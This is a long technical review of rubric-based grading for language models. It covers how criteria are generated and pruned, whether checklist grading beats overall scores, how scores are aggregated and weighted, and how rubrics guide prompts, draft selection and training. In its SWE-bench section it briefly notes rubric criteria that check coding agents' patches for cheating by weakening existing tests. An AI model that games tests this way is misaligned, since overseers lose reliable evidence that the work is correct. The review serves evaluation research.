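Using a weaker model to spot bad criteria is also only a rule of thumb. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, an admission of uncertainty or a refusal, and recommend switching the filter off in such areas, which surely include medical advice. If the weaker model more often told the parent to call a doctor before giving any medicine, the filter could remove a criterion that rewards this.

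Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B as grader. Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, rose from 55.9% to 61.7%. Training with rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt from sample answers raised it to 59.3%. The reward grew by around 150 to 160% during training, compared with 10 to 20% for simpler rubrics. This difference is weak evidence of better answers, because each reward presumably came from a different rubric.

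### RubricHub

RubricHub, which Li and colleagues released in January 2026, starts with a reference answer to each prompt. A model reads the prompt and the answer, then writes criteria under a set of principles similar to those above. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do this separately because any one of them may overlook something. A further call combines their lists, merging criteria only when they mean exactly the same thing. For example, it keeps both "Verify code compiles" and "Verify code compiles without warnings".

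The last stage makes the rubric harder to satisfy. A model compares two answers that already score well and looks for what makes one of them exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles a particular unusual input fast enough. Without this stage, strong models would meet nearly every criterion and have little left to learn from. On the finished rubrics for about 110,000 prompts, even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, earned only about 60% of the points on average.

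Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, in two steps. First, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each of a sample of prompts, and the model learned to imitate the best one if it scored above 60% on the rubric, which left about 30,000 answers. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with the rubrics, again using gpt-oss-120B as the grader. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 44.4 after imitation and to 69.3 after reinforcement learning, above a published score of 67.2 for GPT-5. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of Qwen3-14B scored 46.7 with its reasoning mode off. Li and colleagues name the grader used in training but not the one used for HealthBench, so the narrow lead over GPT-5 should be treated with some caution.

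The three-stage procedure accounts for only part of the rise. With reinforcement learning alone, rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single attempt raised the model's score from 22.8 to 60.9. Adding the principles and the reference answer raised it to 63.8, merging lists from several models raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. The starting model was poor at answering questions of any kind, so training with even plain rubrics could improve it a lot.

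Training worked less well when Li and colleagues added negative criteria, which penalise specific mistakes. The score fell from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to graders' low accuracy on such criteria. A developer could reword the last line of the fever rubric to reward a reply for not stating a dangerously high dose, but a grader would still have to recognise such a dose.

### Criteria that are too fine

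Splitting can continue even when no important differences remain. Shen and colleagues call this over-decomposition and warn that it produces criteria based on quirks of the sampled answers. In one of their examples, a user says that there are 10 apples today and that one was eaten yesterday, and asks how many are left. The answer is 10, since the apple eaten yesterday is already gone. The first list has six criteria, all about giving and explaining this answer. The procedure then adds two that reward imaginative storytelling.

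Presumably some of the sampled answers included an unrequested story about the apples, and two of the rubric's criteria now reward it. With equal weights, a plain and correct explanation can earn at most six of the eight points. This follows from the rule for splitting, because if all eight answers are correct, every criterion about correctness looks too coarse, and the model has to find other differences between the answers.

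The problem is worse when the user wants something simple. In another example, the user asks for the shortest possible email offering to speed up online shops' websites, with a focus on the money they will make. The first seven criteria include a limit of 100 words and a rule against technical detail. The final list has 30 criteria. Two reward a mention of search rankings, two reward tailoring the email to the recipient's line of business, and others require dollar figures, a case study and the names of technologies such as caching. The word limit is gone, and only one criterion still mentions brevity. An email that met all 30 would be far from the short, simple one the user wanted, although Shen and colleagues present the list as an example of finer detail and better coverage.

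RubricHub's examples have the same weakness. In one, a patient who recently had a cast removed after ankle surgery asks why the foot turns red when it is on the floor. At least three of the 30 criteria give points for explaining that gravity makes blood pool in the foot, and two give points for listing warning signs. The last five appear to come from the stage that makes rubrics harder. They require the exact terms "dependent rubor" and "vasomotor instability", a disclaimer with a prescribed sentence, a section with a prescribed heading, and a numbered list with bold headings. These five are worth 42 of the 228 points, so a doctor who explained the redness clearly in everyday language but didn't guess the required wording and format would lose nearly a fifth of the points.

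### Checking whether a criterion is needed

Three papers from the second half of 2026 try to remove such criteria, or at least avoid adding them. Yang and colleagues test whether meeting a criterion improves an answer. In their example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that the answer should check the options in at least two separate steps.

A model first writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. The edit leaves only "29" without an explanation, which is clearly worse, so the criterion seems useful. But this comparison doesn't account for answers that take a different approach. Yang and colleagues therefore have the model write from scratch the best answer it can that breaks the criterion. This answer might say that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The model then edits it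 to meet the criterion by checking the options in two steps. The result is no better, so the criterion is unnecessary.

The rubric starts empty and gains a criterion only if that criterion improves the answer in both comparisons. After at most ten rounds, the rubrics picked the better answer 79.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the criteria written in one attempt. Without the second comparison, the figure was 76.1%. Recursive Rubric Decomposition with equal weights reached only 71.6% in the same test, so its large gains on the older models didn't carry over.

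Yang and colleagues also added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked models which version was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time when it read the two rubrics, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy them. This result counts against the idea that developers can control a model by choosing criteria that look right. People might judge rubrics better than these models did, but they too could learn more by looking at the answers a criterion produces.

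The benefit in training was smaller. Qwen3-4B's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, rose from 73.0 to 76.1 with these rubrics and to 74.6 with the criteria written in one attempt. The rubrics also kept growing after their accuracy levelled off, so the two comparisons let some unnecessary criteria through.

Tkachenko and colleagues use a simpler measure for pruning. A criterion's edge is the share of a strong model's answers that pass it minus the share of a weak model's answers that do. Their procedure, Rubricon, writes five rubrics for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds useful criteria from the other four, along with any explicit request in the prompt that the rubric missed. Further criteria come from flaws that a reviewer finds in deliberately bad answers, and from omissions in answers written to satisfy the whole rubric. Finally, Rubricon removes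 criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could satisfy. In the first round, the average rubric grew from 20.6 criteria to 31.0, and pruning cut it to 26.7.

To test whether this helped, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers to each question with their rubric and with an expert's, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.359 for rubrics written in one attempt, 0.408 after one round and 0.428 after two. Recursive Rubric Decomposition reached 0.393. On a separate dataset, Rubricon matched human preferences 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the next-best method, a difference well within the margin of error.

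Qwen3.5-9B also scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench questions held back from training when it was trained with Rubricon's rubrics than with those from Recursive Rubric Decomposition. Still, a correlation of 0.43 leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the finished rubrics.

Even a procedure that prunes criteria can keep invalid ones if it relies on sample answers. Qian and colleagues chose among revised criteria by how well each one separated six sample answers and how consistently different graders applied it. Of the criteria that did best, 17.8% were not valid requirements of the task. When the researchers checked the criteria's meaning first, none were invalid, and most of the improvement in separation and consistency remained. The check barely changed accuracy on a difficult test, where graders picked the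 better of two answers 49.9% of the time with it, 49.0% without it, and 48.1% using criteria written directly.

Qian and colleagues also measured how many of the experts' criteria a model's list covers. They compared writing a flat list with building an outline, in which a model names broad qualities and then divides each into criteria. One grader found 57.4% of the experts' criteria in the outlines and 52.2% in the flat lists. But repeated attempts at a flat list averaged 56.8%, so the real advantage of outlining may be less than a percentage point. A second grader found only 43.9% in the outlines, so by either count they missed more than 40% of what the experts considered important.

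### Criteria for plans

Nearly all the advice on writing criteria is to make them independent. Li and colleagues don't want one criterion to depend strongly on another, and Tkachenko and colleagues want a grader to be able to judge each criterion without reading the rest. Independent criteria suit a reply to a parent, but the steps of a plan depend on one another, so a plan can meet criteria that check each step separately and still fail.

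Criteria that each check a single step can miss an error between steps. A plan for giving a child medicine might have six steps, with one criterion for each. In one step, the parent weighs the child on a scale that shows pounds. In the next, the parent multiplies this number by the dose per kilogram on the label. A grader who looks at each step separately finds no error in the weighing or the multiplication. All six steps pass, but the child gets more than twice the right dose because the weight was never converted to kilograms.

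The verdict on the calculation established only that the dose is right if the number from the previous step is a weight in kilograms, and nobody checked whether it was. A rubric for a plan therefore needs criteria for the links between steps, such as "The dose calculation uses the child's weight in kilograms". This criterion is still atomic and self-contained, but the grader has to see both steps to judge it. Six steps form 15 pairs, and only a few of the links matter. Choosing them requires knowing how such plans fail, which a model also needs to know to think of the warning signs.

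Some requirements apply to the whole plan, not to a single step or pair of steps. Each dose may be safe while the daily total is too high. Order also matters, because a check for warning signs is no help if it comes only after several hours of treatment. A rubric can include criteria for the daily total and the order, but going through the steps one at a time won't produce them. Adding up points would also be misleading, since a six-step plan whose only mistake is a dangerous dose would still pass on five steps.

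There is little evidence on how well models write such criteria. Li and colleagues say they have not yet explored long tasks that require multi-step planning with RubricHub, and Tkachenko and colleagues tested only single replies. A more direct check is to work through the plan with numbers and pass each result to the next step, as factored decomposition does with its answers. For a two-year-old who weighs 26 pounds, the calculation would then start from 26 kilograms, an implausible weight at that age.

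## Whether grading by criteria is more accurate, and how the answers are added up

A grader with a complete list of sound criteria can still give the fever reply the wrong score, either because it misjudges some of the criteria or because the aggregation rule combines correct verdicts badly. The third premise is that verdicts on single criteria are more accurate than an overall verdict and that they add up correctly.

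Researchers who test this premise measure both agreement and accuracy. Agreement is how often several graders give the same text the same score. Accuracy is how closely a grader's scores match those of people who know the subject. Graders can agree and still be inaccurate, just as three bathroom scales can all read two kilos too high.

### Yes/no questions in place of a scale

A common way to grade a summary is to ask a model for a score from 1 to 5 on a quality such as fluency. Fluency covers several things, and graders differ over what separates a 3 from a 4. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced each of these scales with a checklist of yes/no questions, about 25 per quality for summaries. People divided each quality into parts (fluency became formatting, grammar, completeness and readability) and wrote a first question for each part. GPT-4o then added related and more detailed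 questions. For example, it turned a question about spelling into one about the spelling of proper nouns. A filter removed duplicates and questions that belonged to another quality. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

Twelve models graded summaries and conversational replies that people had already rated. The main comparison was with G-Eval, an earlier method in which the grader gives one score for each quality. The figures below are the correlation, averaged over the twelve graders, and Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect).

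| | One score per quality | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, summaries | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with people, conversations | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Agreement between graders, summaries | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between graders, conversations | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Agreement rose much more than correlation with human scores did, though the size of the rise depends on the statistic. Measured by Fleiss' kappa, agreement on the conversations was already 0.34 with single scores, so the checklist added only 0.11. The gains in correlation varied by model and task. On summaries, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Mistral-Small's improved greatly on summaries but fell from 0.58 to 0.47 on conversations.

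One of the conversations is about a concert by the band Creed that was so bad that four audience members sued. The reply under test says that it sounds familiar and was "really cool". People gave this full marks for naturalness, G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5, and the checklist gave it 7 out of 8. The checklist came much closer to the human score, and it also shows that the reply lost a point because the grader judged that not every sentence related to the topic. The other seven questions cover matters such as repetition, tone, jargon and grammar, and none covers whether it makes sense to call a disastrous concert cool.

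Lee and colleagues also had three people answer the checklist for 20 summaries. The models' checklist scores correlated with the people's at about 0.73, so the models seem to have answered the questions much as people do. The people's checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the summaries' earlier overall ratings. Some of the disagreement is presumably noise in the ratings, but some may reflect aspects of quality that the questions don't cover, and 20 summaries are too few to tell.

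Yes/no criteria can also make graders agree on which models are best. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese and had three models from different companies grade the replies of 16 chatbots. When the graders scored each reply from 1 to 10, GPT-4.1 and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 put GPT-5.2 first, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash put Google's Gemini 3 Pro first. The pair of graders that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 chatbots with these scores, compared with 14 with yes/no criteria. After the researchers removed about a third of the criteria as uninformative or unreliable, all three graders ranked the 16 chatbots in the same order.

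They chose which criteria to remove by looking at the verdicts on these same 16 chatbots, mostly from these same three graders, so a new set of chatbots might not produce a perfect result. They also didn't compare the results with human judgement. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria using three reference answers, one of them its own, and then came first with every grader. It may well be the best of the 16, but the graders' agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that the criteria favour its answers.

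### Legal answers and two kinds of expert score

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, compared a grader with lawyers. Their 224 questions about American law each come with a reference answer by a specialist editor, who separated the required information from material that is merely helpful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the grader, turned the required information into yes/no criteria. The share of criteria that an answer meets is its recall. The grader also broke each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. The share of claims that the reference supports is the answer's precision. With precision P and recall R, the combined score is

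F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more influence. If the reference supports four of an answer's six claims and the answer meets three of four criteria, P is 0.67, R is 0.75 and F₂ is 0.73.

Lawyers with at least ten years' experience graded 100 answers from five models in the same two parts. The grader's F₂ correlated with theirs at 0.78. When the same grader gave one overall score from 0 to 4, the correlation was 0.35. Yu and colleagues present this as strong evidence for decomposition. But the lawyers also gave overall scores to GPT-4o's answers to all 224 questions, and these are evidence for overall scoring.

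| Grader's method | Correlation with lawyers' two-part scores | Correlation with lawyers' overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part score | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| One overall score | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Each method was better at predicting the grades of lawyers who had graded in the same way. The 0.78 therefore shows that the grader can carry out the decomposed procedure much as a lawyer does, but not that the procedure gives the verdict a lawyer would give after simply reading the answer. That verdict may reflect the quality of the argument, which the two-part score ignores. It may also be wrong because the lawyer didn't notice a missing statute. Only one lawyer graded each answer, so we can't check how much the lawyers would have agreed.

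The clearest benefit was in finding omissions. Two earlier methods ask the grader for one score for precision and one for recall. Their recall scores correlated with the lawyers' at 0.56 and 0.53, compared with 0.80 for the decomposed method. On precision, all three correlations were between 0.66 and 0.69. This makes sense because a grader can see the claims in an answer but needs a list to notice what is missing. For the fever reply, a list should help most in catching warning signs that a fluent reply leaves out.

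Yu and colleagues already had expert-written references stating what each answer must contain, which developers often lack. The grader drew 979 criteria from those references. Experts then reviewed the criteria, leaving 87% unchanged, revising 12%, rejecting 7 criteria and adding 20 new ones.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

In April 2026 the American research organisation RAND published a much less favourable result. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of grading.

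| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call contains the task, the text and the rubric with a description of each possible score, and returns one score |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples |
| List of items | A separate call for each item returns 0 or 1, and the score is the sum |
| Criteria decomposition | A model turns the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, the grader scores these, and fitted weights combine the scores |
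| Prompt optimisation | A program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the error on artificial examples |

Experts had already graded all the texts, which were 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests from a test called HarmBench, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and the records of 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA from a supplier. Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance between a grader's score and the experts', scaled so that they could compare tests with different numbers of points. The table gives the error with a single rubric, then the error with the method that splits the rubric, which was criteria decomposition for the essays and harmful requests and a list of items for the biology and DNA tests.

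| Grader | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

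Criteria decomposition was worse in all ten comparisons. The difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on the essays, but on the harmful requests decomposition multiplied the error by 1.7 to 2.9. The list of items reduced the error of the three smaller models on the biology answers and increased it everywhere else. With only 48 answers, most of the biology differences are within the margin of error, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku's is large. The list worked better for questions with more items, but very few questions had long lists.

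More elaborate instructions did not help. Metaprompting raised the error on harmful requests to between 0.44 and 0.52, and prompt optimisation raised it on the essays to 0.20 or more for all four OpenAI models. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, and suggest trying a list of items when the model is small or the list is long.

The report's headline figure is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares the five models with weaker graders, which were GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders and Prometheus, an older open model built for grading, on the harmful requests. The weaker graders also used a single rubric, so the figure shows the benefit of a better grader, not an advantage over decomposition. Decomposition also beat Prometheus, by 11 to 17 points with every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence against decomposition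 is in the table above.

### What could reconcile the results

RAND's single rubric already sets out detailed criteria. The essay rubric describes each of its six levels in terms of argument, evidence, organisation, vocabulary and grammar, and the biology rubrics are lists of one-point items. Dev and colleagues therefore compared a whole expert rubric with the same rubric split into parts, whereas Lee and colleagues compared a long checklist with a scale and a short definition of the quality being rated. It is quite possible that writing down the criteria helps but splitting them further doesn't. This explanation seems to fit both sets of results best, but neither group ran both comparisons on the same texts.

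RAND also gave each subcriterion its own scale, with a description of every level, instead of a yes/no question. The grader still had to decide between a 3 and a 4, but now six or nine times. Lee and colleagues blame this kind of decision for the disagreement between graders. Neither group tested whether yes/no subcriteria would have fixed RAND's method.

Dev and colleagues partly tested whether the grader's strength matters by running every method with five models, some larger and some smaller. The results on the biology answers fit their explanation that small models struggle to keep track of many items at once. The pattern doesn't extend to criteria decomposition, which hurt Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller models, more than any other model on the harmful requests. None of the five was a reasoning model, and all are well behind the graders developers can use now. A stronger grader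 may need less help from a list, but RAND's data aren't enough to tell.

Splitting can also remove context, as it did when Qian and colleagues hid a rubric's headings from the grader. In a pilot experiment, Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference between asking their questions one at a time and all together. Questions about spelling or repetition probably need little context beyond the text itself. RAND's list of items, another test of separate calls, had mixed results. The effect of lost context therefore seems to depend on the criteria, and no one has measured how much of RAND's result is due to lost context.

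When the task is to choose between two answers, scoring each one separately also removes context, because the grader can't compare them. If both replies to the parent explain that the dose depends on weight, both pass a yes/no criterion for it, even if one explains it far better. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,785 pairs of answers to programming tasks, using people's preferences as the standard. The grader chose correctly 60.4% of the time when it compared the two answers as a whole. Five methods that scored each answer separately by criteria were correct 48.1% to 55.0% of the time, and the best of them was a version of Recursive Rubric Decomposition. When the grader instead decided which answer was better on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%.

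Most of the loss thus came from scoring the answers separately, though some of the recovery may be because the new procedure also has a final grader weigh the verdicts instead of adding them up. The complete system, which used written guidance about what people had preferred in other examples, reached 66.3%. The grader reached 64.4% with this guidance and no criteria, so the criteria and the other steps added only about two points. Rubric-based training usually scores each reply separately, so the same loss could occur there.

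A search program chose RAND's weights by minimizing the error on 85 artificial examples. With the same arrangement of criteria, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 0.090 on the artificial essays and 0.142 on the real ones. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely. The artificial essays may also have been easier to grade, since the researchers kept only those on which two models agreed about the score. They report no run with equal weights, so the effect of the weights is unknown.

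### The score and what it hides

Suppose that every verdict is correct. The aggregation rule still decides which reply wins. A simple rule adds the weights of the positive criteria that a reply meets to the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, then divides by the total of all absolute weights. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

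S = [Σ wᵢcᵢ (positive criteria) + Σ |wᵢ|(1 − cᵢ) (negative criteria)] / Σ |wᵢ| (all criteria).

The fever rubric has weights of 5 for the urgent signs, 3 for body weight, 2 for plain language and −5 for a dangerously high dose, so the divisor is 15. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but states a dangerous dose gets 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 of 15 points. A reply that only names the urgent signs also gets 10, with 5 for the signs and 5 for avoiding the dangerous dose. A reply that meets the body weight and plain language criteria and avoids the dangerous dose, but leaves out the urgent signs, gets 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. The rule therefore gives the first reply, which could poison the child, the same score as the other two.

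A veto sets the score to zero if the reply does something unacceptable, and a mandatory criterion does the same if the reply omits something essential.

| Reply | Weighted sum | With a veto on a dangerous dose | With urgent signs also mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all positive criteria, safe | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| Meets all positive criteria, dangerous dose | 10/15 | 0 | 0 |
| Names urgent signs only | 10/15 | 10/15 | 10/15 |
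| Explains dose plainly, no urgent signs | 10/15 | 10/15 | 0 |
| Empty reply | 5/15 | 5/15 | 0 |

The empty reply earns a third of the points under the plain sum because it avoids the dangerous dose. HealthBench instead subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the maximum possible positive points, and raises negative results to zero. The empty reply then gets 0, but the three tied replies still tie, now at 5/10. Apart from the floor, the two rules rank replies to the same question identically, because both depend only on points earned minus penalties. The floor loses information, because the reply about the bleeding patient gets the same zero as a much worse one would.

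Increasing the penalty is a softer alternative to a veto. A developer who sets it at −5 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that naming the urgent signs exactly makes up for a dangerous dose. At −6, the dangerous reply scores below the one that only names the urgent signs. At −11, it scores below the empty reply, because the penalty outweighs all its other merits combined.

With a veto, a single mistaken verdict can decide the whole score. Suppose a grader wrongly sees a dangerous dose in 4% of safe replies. A perfect reply then loses 1.3 percentage points on average under the weighted sum and 4 under the veto. Graders appear to be particularly unreliable on negative criteria, so a veto would often depend on the least reliable verdicts. RubricHub gives this unreliability as the explanation for its disappointing results with negative criteria. In training, a veto can also leave the model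 with nothing to learn from. If every reply it writes to a question contains a dangerous dose, all of them score zero, including those that come closer to being safe.

Human rubrics often contain rules of this kind. RAND's rubric for harmful requests doesn't count a reply that merely discusses the harmful behaviour, or one that contains no code when the request was for code. The essay rubric assigns a 3 to an essay with "one or more" of several weaknesses. A weighted sum of subcriteria can't express such rules exactly. A long, fluent reply that discusses a harmful request without complying could collect points on several subcriteria, while the experts would give it zero. This may partly explain why decomposition did so badly on that test, but Dev and colleagues didn't try a different rule for combining the scores.

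The legal score F₂ lies between a sum and a veto. If either precision or recall is zero, F₂ is zero, however high the other is. But a precision of 0.42, typical of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in that study, still gives an F₂ of 0.78 when recall is 1. A long answer can therefore include many unsupported claims and still score well if it covers everything required.

### Where the weights come from

Experts can fix the weights in advance, as physicians did for HealthBench. A developer who changes a weight from 2 to 5 can then calculate exactly how each score will change. Equal weights make a topic's importance depend on how many questions cover it, even though they look more neutral. A checklist with six questions about style and two about safety gives style three times the influence. Malaquias Junior and colleagues also pool their criteria across all conversations, so a conversation with 16 criteria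 counts twice as much as one with 8.

Another approach is to show a grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this implicit aggregation, and calls the weighted sum explicit aggregation. It tested both as training rewards, and implicit aggregation did somewhat better on medical questions. With implicit aggregation, the grader can recognise that a dangerous dose outweighs good prose even if the rubric has no veto rule. RAND's single rubric works in much the same way, and so does the final grader in *CriterAlign*, which can let one serious programming error outweigh several small advantages in style.

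The disadvantage of implicit aggregation is that the grader still makes an overall judgement at the last step, and much of how it does so is hidden. In *Prosa*, the graders' rankings differed when each grader saw a checklist and then gave a single score from 1 to 10. A developer can still edit the rubric, but can't calculate how the edit will change the score. Implicit aggregation may give a better score for the reply to the parent, but less control over how the grader reaches it.

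Weights can also correct for criteria that repeat one another. Suppose three criteria each favour the better reply by the same average margin, with equally large random errors. The errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third's are independent. Equal weights give the similar pair 67% of the influence. The weights that best separate the signal from the noise are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and μ is the list of average margins. Here they are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, which reduces the pair's share to 53%. The weighting rule in Recursive Rubric Decomposition has the same purpose.

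But graders' verdicts on two criteria can also be correlated because some replies are more careful than others. Careful replies may both name the urgent signs and give a safe dose, while careless ones do neither. A correction based on the verdicts alone would then reduce the weight of both criteria, even though a child needs both the urgent signs to be named and the dose to be safe.

Test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a further source of weights. In one standard model, the probability that a writer of ability θ meets criterion i is

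1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))),

where bᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion and aᵢ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If the model holds, the sum Σ aᵢcᵢ contains everything that the verdicts reveal about ability, so each criterion's discrimination is its natural weight. A criterion with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much as one with 0.5. The "edge" that Rubricon uses to prune criteria, the pass rate of strong models minus that of weak ones, is a simple version of the same idea.

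The filters in *Prosa* apply this thinking in an all-or-nothing way. They drop criteria that every chatbot passes, that every chatbot fails, or that the two best chatbots fail while the worst one passes. They also drop criteria whose verdicts change when the grader repeats the grading. The filters removed 4,512 of 12,920 criteria and widened the average gap between neighbouring chatbots from 2.22 points to 3.26. Much of this 47% increase comes simply from having fewer criteria. Removing the same number of criteria on which all the chatbots had the same result would widen the gaps by 54% without adding any information.

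Test theory also assumes that one underlying ability explains all the verdicts. A chatbot can write clearly but know little medicine, so a single ability may not describe replies to the parent well. Discrimination measures how well a criterion separates the models in the sample, which has little to do with how much the criterion matters to a sick child. If none of those models states a dangerous dose, the criterion against it doesn't separate them and gets no weight, and a physician would have to restore that weight by hand.

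## How criteria are used to guide what a model produces

A developer with a finished rubric for the fever question can use it in several ways. They can include its criteria, such as "Names the signs that need urgent care", in the prompt. They can have the model write several drafts, score each one against the rubric, and send the parent the draft with the highest score. They can also use the scores as rewards in training. Of these, only training changes the model's parameters.

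| Use of the criteria | What they change | What happens without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The text the model reads before this reply | The next reply is as good or bad as it would have been anyway |
| To choose among drafts | Which draft the user sees | The user gets an ordinary draft |
| As a reward | The parameters, and so all later replies | The model keeps the habits it has learned |

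The lasting effect of a reward is also a risk. A developer who finds a mistake in a criterion can correct it in a prompt in a minute, but has to retrain a model that was already trained with the faulty criterion.

### Criteria in the prompt

Criteria in a prompt can help a model use knowledge it wouldn't otherwise apply. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading is wrong. In one, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and a demand for exclusivity. These terms suggest that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the offer, but models tend to ignore them and calculate a valuation. Any reply that fails one of five mandatory criteria scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met all five on 27.9% of the tasks, although Maloo reports that the same models explain the relevant concepts correctly when asked about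 them directly.

The test prompts contained no hints because an instruction such as "consider adversarial dynamics" would have turned a test of recognising the problem into a test of following instructions. A developer who wants a good answer should include the hint. But somebody has to know which hint to give, and a parent who asks about a fever doesn't supply a rubric. The prompt also provides no check that the model has followed the hint.

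### Choosing among drafts

Choosing among drafts adds a check on the output, since a grader scores what the model wrote. But this works only if the model sometimes writes a good reply. If one draft in ten names the urgent signs, 16 drafts have an 81% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If only one in a hundred does, the chance is 15%.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used rubrics to choose among patches, which are sets of edits meant to fix a fault in a program. Developers usually check a patch by running tests. This requires a working copy of the program with everything it depends on, and a new fault may need new tests. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, tried to do without them:

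1. An agent, here Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tools for searching and reading files, explores the program's code for up to 30 turns. It cannot see the official fix or the tests that decide whether a patch works.
2. The agent writes a checklist, usually of about 20 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. They cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they do what the problem report asks, whether they avoid cheating (e.g. by weakening existing tests), and whether the code should run.
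3. GPT-5 reads each patch and gives a yes or no on every criterion, without running any code. The patch that earns the largest share of the total weight wins.

In *Agentic Rubrics*, a shorter account of the work, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) compare the agent to a senior engineer who reads the surrounding code before judging someone else's change.

The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, each with hidden tests. Two open models from Alibaba wrote 16 patches for every problem. The table shows the percentage of problems where the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

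| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other 15 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Holistic judgement by GPT-5 | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Hidden tests (the best possible choice) | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Perfect selection would have raised Qwen3-32B's score 28.8 points above random selection, while the rubric raised it 18.0 points and holistic judgement 14.5. The rubric's score of 54.2% has a margin of ±2.2 points, so its lead of about four points over holistic judgement isn't decisive, but the similar lead in both models supports it. The rubric was the cheapest of the three methods that used an agent, at about 29 cents per problem for all 16 patches, compared with 52 cents for tests.

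Splitting the verdict into criteria doesn't explain the whole lead. When Claude wrote the rubric from the problem report without seeing the code, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. The drop left Qwen3-32B slightly below holistic judgement, so the benefit for that model came from the agent having read the code.

Reading the code makes criteria more specific, which can be a drawback. Without access to the code, Claude wrote that a patch should target the parts of a parser that handle relational operators, but with access it specified a method called visit_Compare in a particular class. The second criterion is easy to check, but it would fail a correct patch that solved the problem another way. The official patches, written by people, pass all the hidden tests but earned on average only 82% of the points in Claude's rubrics. They lost points most noticeably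 on criteria about where and how much to edit.

Raghavendra and colleagues looked at cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In 54% of the failed criteria, the objection seemed valid, for example that the patch hid a symptom without fixing its cause. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise of little use. GPT-5 made these judgements too, so they are not an independent check on its grading.

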